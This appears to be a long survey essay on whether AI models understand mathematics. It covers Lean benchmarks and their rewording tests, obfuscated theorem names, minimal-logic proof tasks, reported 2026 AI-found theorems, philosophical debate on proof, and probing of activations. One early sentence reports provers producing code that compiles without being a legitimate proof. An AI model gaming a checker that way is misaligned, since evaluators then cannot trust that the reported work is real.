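When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions. This is a much stronger guarantee than a correct final answer gives, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. The claim that x − 5 = 0 has exactly one solution is therefore false for Lean's natural numbers, although it is true in ordinary arithmetic. A badly copied assumption can also make a theorem trivial. If a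 statement assumes that some natural number is less than zero, any conclusion follows.

Mistakes like these affect benchmark scores, because most formal benchmarks consist of problems translated from ordinary language. The Meituan LongCat Team (2026) found in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that automatic translation sometimes changed a problem's meaning, and used a language model to filter out such cases. Provers have also produced code that compiles without being a legitimate proof, so careful evaluations check more than whether it compiles.

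Acceptance is also weak evidence of how a model found the proof. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 gaps that mathematicians had left in real Lean projects. A fixed list of standard tactics, run without any language model, filled 8.4% of them. On a single attempt, GPT-5.2 filled 6.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 filled 7.8% and Gemini 3 Pro filled 11.0%. Some gaps can therefore be filled without understanding the theorems. A model that calls a powerful tactic may leave most of the mathematics to Lean, just as a model that writes a Python program leaves the calculation to the computer.

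*TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) tested small provers on classical theorems. The successful proofs from one of them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, were typically about eight times as long as the reference proofs. Pham and colleagues take this as a sign of long trial and error with tactics rather than a compact plan. The comparison is a little unfair, since people usually tidy a proof before they publish it, and a long proof is as valid as a short one. But on Avigad's account of understanding as a set of abilities, understanding a proof includes seeing why its steps come in a certain order, and Lean doesn't test for that.

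### Equivalent theorems, unequal results

Olejniczak and colleagues tested whether provers do equally well on different versions of the same theorem. They define a prover's success rate on theorem T as the total probability of all the proofs it might write that Lean would accept:

$$s_\theta(T) = \sum_{\mathbf{t}} p_\theta(\mathbf{t} \mid T)\, \mathbf{1}\big[\mathbf{t}(\mathcal{L}(T)) = \varnothing\big]$$

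Here **t** is a sequence of tactics, p_θ is the probability that the model writes it, and the last factor is 1 if the sequence proves T and 0 otherwise. A prover has success invariance if s_θ(T) = s_θ(T′) whenever T and T′ are equivalent. Two statements are equivalent if tactics lead from each to the other. A tactic can weaken x > 1 to x > 0, but no tactic can recover x > 1 from x > 0, so these two statements are not equivalent.

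The researchers started from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal problems, many from school contests, split evenly into validation and test sets. GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 new versions of each problem. One original problem defines S as the set of positive whole numbers x for which x² + 4x + 4 < 20 and asks for a proof that S has two members. In a new version, the condition is (x + 2)² < 20, and the last line is "2 = the size of S" instead of "the size of S = 2". The researchers removed versions that were needlessly complicated or too easy, and kept those with a Lean proof that they were equivalent to the original. About 5,700 statements remained.

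Each prover had eight attempts at a theorem, which counted as solved if Lean accepted at least one proof. The table shows the percentage of theorems each prover solved when all eight attempts were on the original statement, and when all eight were on one randomly chosen new version.

| Prover | Validation, original | Validation, rewritten | Test, original | Test, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
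| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 |

All three provers violate success invariance, and counting a theorem as proved if any of eight attempts succeeds probably masks much of the effect. If a prover's success rate per attempt on some theorem fell from 90% to 30%, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts would fall only from almost 100% to 94%.

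DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lost 7.3 points on the validation half and 2.0 on the test half. Olejniczak and colleagues think this is because developers use validation problems to choose between versions of a model, which favours versions that suit the exact wording of those problems. Alternatively, the prover may have lost more on the validation half because it solved more of the original problems there and so had more successes to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, since it lost 9% of its successes on the validation half and 3% on the test half.

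The same prover can also reason in words before writing the proof. With eight attempts, this raised its score from 61.7% to 71.0% on the original test problems and from 71.1% to 75.9% on the rewritten validation problems. On the original validation problems, whose wording was most likely to be familiar, the score hardly changed, from 78.4% to 78.1%. With reasoning, the drop from original to rewritten problems was also almost the same on both halves, at 2.2 points for validation and 2.5 for test. This pattern fits the explanation that familiarity with the wording had raised the validation score, though it doesn't show whether the familiarity came from choosing between versions or from training.

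The main experiments leave out provers that reason in words, because reasoning makes each attempt about nine times as long. In a smaller experiment, three such provers lost between 2.8 and 4.7 points on their first attempt and at most 2.0 points with 32 attempts. All three have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

Lean does not automatically treat n + 1 and 1 + n as the same expression, so a proof that works for one statement can fail for an equivalent one and may need an extra step. Even a perfect reasoner might therefore take longer on some versions, and small drops in score could reflect these extra steps rather than reliance on wording. This doesn't explain the most extreme cases, in which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at an original statement but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a new version. In those cases, failure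 on the original statement was no evidence that the prover lacked the mathematics.

### Inequalities built from simpler ones

*Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes larger changes to 75 fairly easy inequalities. Take x² + y² ≥ 2xy, for nonnegative x and y. One kind of change multiplies the inequality by a copy of itself in new variables, which gives (x² + y²)(z² + w²) ≥ 4xyzw. Another replaces each variable with an expression such as its square root, which gives x + y ≥ 2√x√y. Anyone who can prove the original inequality should find both of these easy.

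DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did not. Olejniczak and colleagues report that with 32 attempts it proved 64.8% of the original inequalities and 34.8% of the transformed ones. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, it averaged about 66% and 45%. The two papers' results may differ because Olejniczak and colleagues ran the prover without written reasoning.

The transformed inequalities are not strictly equivalent to the originals, so the drop does not violate success invariance. To prove the product, a prover has to prove both halves and then justify multiplying them. If it proved each half in 50% of its attempts, independently, it would prove both in only 25%. This may explain part of the drop on products, although a prover that has proved one half could prove the other by copying the proof with new letters. It can't explain the drop when the variables change, because there is still only one inequality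 to prove.

Zhao and colleagues also concluded that models still struggled with a correct Lean proof of the original inequality in the prompt, but their results were mixed. For one reasoning model, with 128 attempts, the extra proof raised success on products of Cauchy–Schwarz-type inequalities from about 33% to 84%, while success on products of inequalities between arithmetic and geometric means fell from 19% to 16%. The model could evidently reuse a proof in some cases, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to combine results.

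The provers' written comments often named the right theorem or described how to split the problem, but instead of following this plan, the Lean code called `nlinarith`, a tactic that tries to derive an inequality by combining known ones. This shortcut works on many small inequalities and plausibly fails more often as the expressions grow. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, usually solved such combined problems in ordinary language. The provers' failures are therefore better evidence of difficulty turning a plan into Lean than of missing knowledge about inequalities.

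Zhao and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-SFT on about 8,000 proofs of inequalities built from 25 of the originals. The model's success rate on products of those inequalities rose from 4% to 56%, but it hardly improved on transformed versions of the other 50 originals.

### Theorems with scrambled names

A theorem's name could help a model recall a proof it has seen. For example, Lean's name for the theorem that a + b = b + a is `add_comm`. To remove this help, Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, scrambled the names of the definitions, operations, axioms and theorems in the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that derives arithmetic from a few axioms. Li called the result the Obfuscated Natural Number Game.

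The test has 68 theorems at six noise levels, from the original names to completely random strings. At noise level λ, the program replaces each character with probability λ^2.5, which is about 2% at level 0.2, 28% at level 0.6 and 100% at level 1. It also inserts and deletes some characters. Five models tried every theorem five times at each level. The prompt included the definitions, the earlier theorems and the permitted tactics.

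GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost accuracy as the names changed, but Li found no statistically significant loss for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2. All five models took longer to answer. Li concludes that the two models that lost accuracy rely on the meanings of names, while the other three can reason from the structure of the theory.

The conclusion about the three robust models is too strong. Li's test compares the differences between noise levels with the variation between repeated runs. For GPT-5 it gave a p-value of 0.086, which means that if the names made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about 9% of the time. That is not significant at the usual 5% level, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5 did equally well at every noise level. If scrambling the names really made a model lose two of the 68 theorems, or about three percentage points, and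 its score varied by three or four points from run to run, a test with five runs per level would usually miss the loss. To support a claim of equal accuracy, Li would need to show that any loss is smaller than some stated margin.

This also doesn't mean that GPT-5 is more robust than GPT-4o, whose p-value was 0.024. The two p-values fall on either side of the significance threshold but are not far apart, and Li did not test the difference between the models directly.

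Scrambling also leaves the structure of arithmetic intact. The game defines addition by two rules, where S(b) is the number after b:

$$a + 0 = a, \qquad a + S(b) = S(a + b)$$

With new names, the rules might become

$$a \star k = a, \qquad a \star q(b) = q(a \star b)$$

A model that has seen many treatments of arithmetic could recognize the pattern and recall the usual proofs. Li acknowledges this but notes that no model translated the scrambled terms back or mentioned the standard axioms of arithmetic in its answers. This is weak evidence against recall, because a model's activations may contain information that doesn't appear in its written answer.

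On the structuralist view, a model that recognized arithmetic under new names would still have identified the pattern of relations that arithmetic is about. The experiment is evidence that the models that kept their accuracy don't depend on familiar names, but they may still depend on having seen arithmetic before. A stricter test would use axioms that no textbook contains, as Li suggests.

The slower answers are harder to interpret. Li attributes them to a longer search or to reconstructing the theory. But random strings also break into more tokens than ordinary words, so a model needs more time to read and write the same proof. Li measured the time between sending a question and receiving the answer, which can't separate these causes.

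### Proofs in a minimal language

A model can fail in Lean because it doesn't know the right command. Lean has a huge library of theorems and tactics, and few models write Lean well without extensive training on it. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Arkoudas and Batzoglou reduce this problem by using a logical language small enough to explain in a prompt. In one of their tasks, 24 models wrote proofs for 400 problems about statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". The symbols had no particular meaning, so knowledge of mathematics was little help.

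Arkoudas and Batzoglou marked each proof with two checkers, a strict one that rejected any error and a lenient one that repaired small errors and looked for the first serious one. On one long problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a correct strategy in English but then made a mistake with brackets. In the proof language, "p and q and r" means "p and (q and r)", so the left part is p, but Gemini treated "p and q" as the left part. The strict checker rejected the proof at that step.

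In another task, models had to check 300 proofs for errors, and 53 of the proofs were faulty. A model earned credit for a faulty proof only if it found the faulty step. The table gives the percentage of correct results for five of the models.

| Model | Writing proofs, strict | Writing proofs, lenient | Checking all 300 proofs | Checking the 53 faulty proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 93 | 75 |
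| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 84 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 | 76 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 21 | 60 | 78 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Lenient marking raised the writing score by an average of 19 points across all 24 models. It helped the weakest and strongest models least, because the weakest rarely had a sound plan and the strongest rarely made small errors.

The lenient scores are probably closer to what psychologists call competence, but they depend on which errors one forgives. The lenient checker ignores double negations and lets a model take the left part of a statement when it names the rule for the right part, even though the prompt stated how to read "p and q and r". Arkoudas and Batzoglou treat such errors as slips, but some could equally mean that a model has not learned the rule, especially if it keeps making the same error.

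The checking scores can also mislead, because a program that called every proof correct would score 82%, more than DeepSeek-R1's 78% on the full set. Some weaker models had the opposite bias. DeepSeek-V3 reported an error in all 247 sound proofs. Scores on the faulty proofs are more informative, because a model gets credit only by finding the error.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also compared what models wrote in proofs with what they answered when asked about the same inferences separately. Models often used a faulty step in a proof and then rejected the same step in isolation. To measure this, the researchers define an epistemic stability index:

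$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{\log(1 + \gamma r)}{\log(1 + \gamma)}$$

Here r is the share of answers in one set that conflict with an answer in another set, and γ, normally 5, controls how much a small r lowers the index. The index is 1 when no answers conflict, about 0.77 when 10% do, and 0 when all do.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou report high instability even among the leading models. If a model used one internal record of which conclusions follow from which assumptions both to write a proof and to judge a single step, its answers should usually agree. The model may therefore use different computations for the two tasks. It may also use the same record for both but make more mistakes in a long proof, as people miss errors there that they would notice in a single step. The instability index can't distinguish between these explanations.

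### Whether models track the state of a proof

In the proof that a + a = 4b, `rw [h]` changes the goal, and the next tactic has to suit the new one. Lean tracks these changes exactly, but provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 write the whole proof before Lean runs any of it, without getting the intermediate goals from Lean. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, ask whether language models track such changes internally or only imitate the writing of people who do.

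A record of the proof state can be in the network's activations, in a tool such as Lean, or in text that the model writes and then reads back. A model has less need for an internal record if it writes "the goal is now 2b + 2b = 4b" or receives the current state from Lean before each tactic. A prover that receives the state from Lean will treat two differently worded statements alike if Lean turns them into the same state, because its input is then identical. This gives it a limited form of success invariance by design, so invariance alone is not evidence of an internal record.

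One argument that models imitate proofs is that proofs follow regular patterns. The tactic `ring` often follows `rw`, so a model could write them in that order without keeping track of the goal. Asperti and colleagues think models use similar patterns in ordinary mathematical prose, where certain phrases tend to come before certain algebraic steps. This would explain why the models they discuss, such as Minerva and DeepSeek-R1, could write convincing individual steps and then contradict themselves or argue in a circle. Some of this evidence is out of date, because models now write perfect Olympiad papers.

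But the same models also produced long derivations that split into cases and used earlier results at the right point. Asperti and colleagues conclude that language models have an internal state, but that it is "distributed, soft, and probabilistic", unlike the exact state that Lean maintains. They see no obstacle in principle to a more exact state, but they think training provides too little feedback on the intermediate states of a proof.

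A soft state may still be a representation, because Yetman's conditions do not require a separate, exact symbol for each fact. A pattern spread over thousands of activations could represent the current goal if the network uses it to choose a suitable tactic. Learning from regularities in text does not rule out representation either. The small Othello model learned only from lists of moves and still came to use a record of the board. A prover might likewise predict the next tactic well because it has learned to track the goal.

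Arkoudas and Batzoglou's checking task provides some behavioural evidence, because a model has to know which earlier results are available at a step in order to check it. Among the 12 best models, accuracy did not fall much as proofs grew longer, apart from one family of problems that the researchers analysed separately. But most of these proofs were flat lists in which every earlier result stayed available, so a model could look up any of them in the text.

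Nested proofs are a better test because an assumption made inside a subproof can't be used after the subproof ends. The family that the researchers set aside has many layers of such assumptions and was the hardest for the leading models. Its proofs were also much longer than the others and contained very large formulas, so the results don't show whether the models lost track of the assumptions or had trouble with the length. Researchers could test this more directly by looking for a record of the current goal in a model's activations while it writes a proof, changing that record, and seeing whether the next tactic changes to match.

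## New theorems proved by AI as evidence about understanding

Most of the theorems in these tests already had proofs, which a model might have seen in training. The research results of 2026 avoid this problem, because a new theorem has no published proof to recall. But they are observations of AI systems in use rather than experiments in which someone changed one feature and held the rest fixed, and we mostly hear about the attempts that worked.

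### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n, but a shrunken grid does better. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point in a large grid has 16 others at distance √65 from it. One reaches them by moving 1 and 8 steps, or 4 and 7, in either order and in either direction. If the whole grid shrinks by a factor of √65, these distances all become 1, and there are about 8n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs. Erdős reached

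$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant C, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had proved him wrong. For infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

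The points of Erdős's grid are the Gaussian integers a + bi, and the obvious way to generalize his construction is to choose a richer number system and let the grid grow. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a companion paper by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), Sawin explains that this gives Erdős's bound again for any choice of system, so there is no hint that the choice matters. The model's proof instead keeps the points in a bounded region and makes the number system more and more complex. To show that suitable systems exist, it uses infinite class field towers, which number theorists knew well but had not connected with this problem.

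OpenAI asked the number theorist Daniel Litt to check the proof. He and eight other mathematicians wrote the companion paper, which contains a shorter version of the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026), a paper on translating research into Lean, reports a 14,831-line formal version that takes two older theorems as given.

People chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems and helped polish the text. The model produced the mathematics in one go. According to OpenAI, it was a general-purpose model with no added software to search through proof strategies. OpenAI also published an abridged chain of thought. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, observes that most of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample, and that it goes through many ideas quickly and becomes methodical once it reaches the one that works.

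### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map sends each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near a point, and where the determinant isn't zero, points close together go to different places. The Jacobian conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is invertible, so no two points, however far apart, go to the same place. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, presents a map, found with the AI model Fable, that refutes it:

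$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last coordinate of the image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The other checks are also short, so readers don't have to trust whoever found the map.

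Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao notes that the determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. A general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so three of them have 360. A blind search would therefore be very unlikely to succeed, so something must have guided this one. The guidance could have come from the model's own grasp of the structure, a person's suggestions, or a computer algebra program, and we can't tell from the formula which it was.

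Mathematicians have since explained the example in geometric terms, and Tao worked out a version with fewer apparent coincidences. Because this work came after the discovery, it doesn't show whether the model also had an explanation.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all its non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. This gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge's proof with Claude came out on 20 November as Lean code, without a paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the code has about 17 million lines, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. A prose version ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

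Volunteers checked the code within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it, and two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem exactly matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Experts had vetted that statement, so there is little reason for the usual worry that a formal theorem doesn't mean what its author intended. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

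Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, is the main source on how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and found the right situation to apply them in. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. Stepanov's older proof of a related theorem depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and proposed how long the chain should be.

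Alpöge works at Anthropic and is describing his own collaboration, so his note is weaker evidence about who did what than the Lean code is about the theorem. He also writes that the work began with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the proof drew on very recent work by another company's AI.

### What a new theorem rules out

The unit distance proof is the clearest evidence against recall, because the literature suggested the opposite result and most experts believed Erdős's conjecture. These results also can't be bluffs like those graders found in early Olympiad solutions, because experts or proof checkers have verified them.

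The model may, however, have recalled the ingredients of the unit distance proof. Alon and colleagues trace its main ideas to earlier work in number theory, and Victor Wang, one of the nine, thinks the chain of thought indicates that the model used some of those papers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Shankar, by contrast, credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Both descriptions can be true if the model combined old tools in a new way. Another AI proof, of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, also fits this account. Experts have analyzed that proof, and in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn calls it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas.

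A new combination might still be a lucky find. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a way to think about this, which he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". Imagine the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof, written as k bits. An expert without the hints could try all the possible lists, so the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

where t is the time needed to rebuild the proof from the right hints. With 10 bits there are 1,024 lists to try, and with 40 there are about a trillion. A patient system could stumble on the first kind of proof, but would need good judgement about what to try to find the second.

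Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem is "look for a counterexample", which might take one bit to state, though it would have surprised most experts. A later hint is to use number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. He guesses that the whole list of hints is fairly short, and shorter than the list for Guth and Katz's celebrated proof about a related problem, but he calls this wild speculation. Jacob Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample and failed to find one, warns that finished proofs always look obvious. Nobody can draw up such a list for the Riemann proof yet.

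The successes are also a selected sample. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Litt adds that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the best model solved only two of 68. A low success rate makes it harder to infer a general command of the subject from the successful proofs, though it doesn't make those proofs less valid. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that people could once suspect AI of solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it, but that people had been naming this one in advance for decades.

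### The model or the whole system

The unit distance proof is the best of the three as evidence about a single model, because the only aid OpenAI describes is the model's own written reasoning. But a system of many agents can reach much the same result. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes one that arrived at the central approach of OpenAI's proof. Its agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. They worked in 15 rounds, with a shared record of partial results, objections and failed attempts kept from each round to the next. The developers ran the system after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew that the conjecture was false. If their instructions asked for a counterexample, they gave the system Gowers's first hint.

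Larger projects depend even more on what lies outside the network. When Anthropic had a team of agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, the agents wrote about six billion tokens, and a run of a million tokens could hold only a small part of that. The software kept a graph of the steps and a description of each theorem in ordinary language. An agent working on one lemma could read what it needed from these, so its activations didn't have to contain the rest of the proof.

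Harding and Sharadin would treat such a system as a new model with its own abilities, and on Avigad's ability account even a community of mathematicians can have the relevant abilities. On either view, the system can understand a proof that no part of it understands. The choice between system and network matters more on Beckmann and Queloz's account, which concerns how a network connects facts. If two lemmas are connected only in the project's graph, the network itself does not connect them, though it may have done so when drawing up the graph. In the Riemann case, the system that found the proof also included Alpöge.

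Even a result credited to one network would not show which internal representations that network used. A chain of thought is better evidence of them than the finished proof because it includes failed attempts, but Gowers notes that a lot of "actual thought" may lie behind each step the model writes down. The OpenAI model and Stellar Colosseum could have reached the same idea through quite different internal states.

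### Whether people understand the proof

Much of the debate among mathematicians is about what people gain from these proofs, which is easily confused with whether the model understands them. Alpöge says that he has not mastered large parts of the Riemann argument, and Maier reports that nobody can explain it from end to end. These statements are about human readers, and would be just as true if Claude understood every step or none. A clear proof can also teach people a great deal, as a textbook can, without showing that its source understood it.

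In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since a reader can in principle check it alone. For most of history this was possible because proofs contained ideas that mathematicians could grasp and pass on, even though the written versions had gaps and small mistakes. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable and give people insight, and they deny that the AI "proofs" have met these requirements.

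This is too sweeping for the 2026 results. The unit distance proof became a few pages that a graduate student in number theory could follow, and Thomas Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to his own question of whether it taught us something new about the problem. The argument about trust is not decisive against the Riemann proof either. The people who compiled the code didn't rely on Alpöge's word, though they had to trust their computers and the checkers. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case about insight, because readers learn from a successful check that the theorem is true but not why. Their definition also has the odd consequence that if someone simplifies Alpöge's argument next year, as he expects, the theorem will only then acquire a proof, although its truth was certain all along.

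Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's opposite definition, in which a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. This definition doesn't require anyone to understand the proof, and by this standard the Riemann code is an exemplary proof. Nesterov calls mathematicians' professed loyalty to Hilbert's definition "a convenient lie", because none of them writes papers that way. He draws a comparison with software, where people have accepted programs that nobody understands. For example, a neural network can beat a grandmaster at chess, yet no one can tell from its numbers what insight it uses.

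A related worry is that mathematicians have long used theorems as a proxy for other things they value. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) reports David Bessis's argument that a difficult theorem has served as a public sign of achievements, including developing the language needed to state the theorem. Tao relates the broader problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Solving problems, building theories, training people and developing understanding used to support one another, so success at one could be a proxy for the rest. Idrissi adds that AI is starting to break this connection.

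Idrissi mostly agrees with Bessis and Tao but doesn't think all theorem proving is just a proxy, because knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable in itself. He would still consider the work unfinished if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he couldn't see why the answer was true.

This worry is about what mathematics is for, but it also matters for judging whether a model understands. Proving a hard theorem was good evidence of a person's understanding because people who could do it could usually also explain the proof, teach it and see what to ask next. Researchers have to check whether those abilities go together in a model.

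### The case for calling it understanding

If a young mathematician disproved the unit distance conjecture and went on to prove one open conjecture after another, her colleagues would conclude, without examining her brain, that she understood the mathematics. Gowers writes that if a person had submitted the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended it without hesitation. The ability to produce new, correct and sustained arguments is the best evidence we ever have of understanding in people, and on Avigad's account it is a large part of understanding itself. Anyone who accepts this evidence for people but rejects it for models needs to give a reason for treating them differently.

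One possible reason is that some other ability is missing. Gowers doubts that anyone will find a mathematical ability that models lack altogether, and expects at most to find things that people do more efficiently. Idrissi's experience suggests some candidates. He finds that models write paragraphs that look reasonable individually but don't form a coherent whole, and that they spend several paragraphs on elementary details while mentioning the key point only in a passing phrase. He has also seen little evidence of sustained theory-building. These are one user's impressions, and Gowers expects models to become good at building theories soon. But explaining a proof well is one of the abilities we expect of someone who understands it, so for now the evidence that models can find proofs is stronger than the evidence that they have all the abilities we associate with understanding.

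The other possible reason is that ability, however broad, is never enough for understanding. Searle would say this of any program. Beckmann and Queloz would instead ask how the network connects what it knows. For them, a series of new proofs makes it implausible that a model relies on stored facts alone, but doesn't show which features or circuits it relies on.

The failures that critics could also point to go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reports that a research version of Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis without success, though it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the hypothesis.

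The August failure is therefore weak evidence that the problem was beyond any system built around Claude. It is also hard to say what the first attempt lacked, because by November the model may have changed, OpenAI had announced the result from which Alpöge dates the start of the work, and Alpöge was choosing the direction.

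## Probing: what can be read from a model's activations

Probing gives more direct evidence about a model's internal states than scores and proofs can. Researchers record the model's activations and train a simple program, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from them. If a probe can predict from the activations after "48" that the number is even, the activations carry that information. Carrying such information is one of Yetman's four conditions for a representation.

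### How to train a probe

To find out whether a model records that numbers are even or odd, researchers could take these steps:

1. Write several thousand prompts that contain numbers, and label each number as even or odd.
2. Run the model on every prompt without changing its parameters, and save the activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the number. In Llama-2-7B this gives 4,096 values per prompt.
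3. Train the probe on part of the data to predict the label from the saved values.
4. Measure its accuracy on the rest, and repeat for other layers.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write a linear probe as

$$\hat{y} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here h is the list of activations, A holds one weight per activation for each label, b holds one constant per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two labels, such as even and odd, this amounts to comparing one weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so training the probe searches for a direction along which even and odd numbers separate. For a quantity, such as the size of a number, researchers use linear regression, which predicts a value instead of a label.

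### Controls

High accuracy may be due to the probe rather than the model. The activations after "48" probably still identify the digits, so a complex enough probe could itself compute whether the number is even or divisible by seven.

Hewitt and Liang invented a control task with random labels to measure how much a probe can memorize. They first trained a probe on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

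| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network scored 0.1 points higher on the real tags, but it did almost as well on the random ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as a sign that the probe may have used features unrelated to the property.

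Researchers can also keep memorization from helping the probe by testing it on concepts it wasn't trained on. For example, they might train it on statements about rings and graphs and test it on statements about groups, where the labels it memorized for rings would be useless.

Another control is a classifier that uses only the words of the text. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may just be picking up the text's vocabulary. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for contamination, requires a comparison with the best classifier anyone can build from surface differences between the texts. It also warns that when a linear probe fails to find a property, the property may still be present in another form, or at another layer or token.

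### Why a model may not use what a probe finds

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) explains that researchers train the probe separately from the model, and that the probe's accuracy is not connected to the model's own predictions.

Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy that demonstrated the problem. They trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so learning it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models' activations.

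Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction for a property, removed that direction from the model's activations, and measured how much worse the model performed.

A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because several directions may predict a property equally well even if the model uses only some of them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) probes Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, for which earlier research had found a direction that changes the model's answer. Since a working direction exists, a probe whose direction has no effect has picked a poor one. Probes trained without regularization (usually a penalty on large weights) favour such directions.

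### Numbers: what a probe recovers and what the model answers

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) treats representing how large a number is and calculating with it as separate parts of numeracy. A model might be able to do either without the other, and a wrong answer on a benchmark doesn't show which one is missing.

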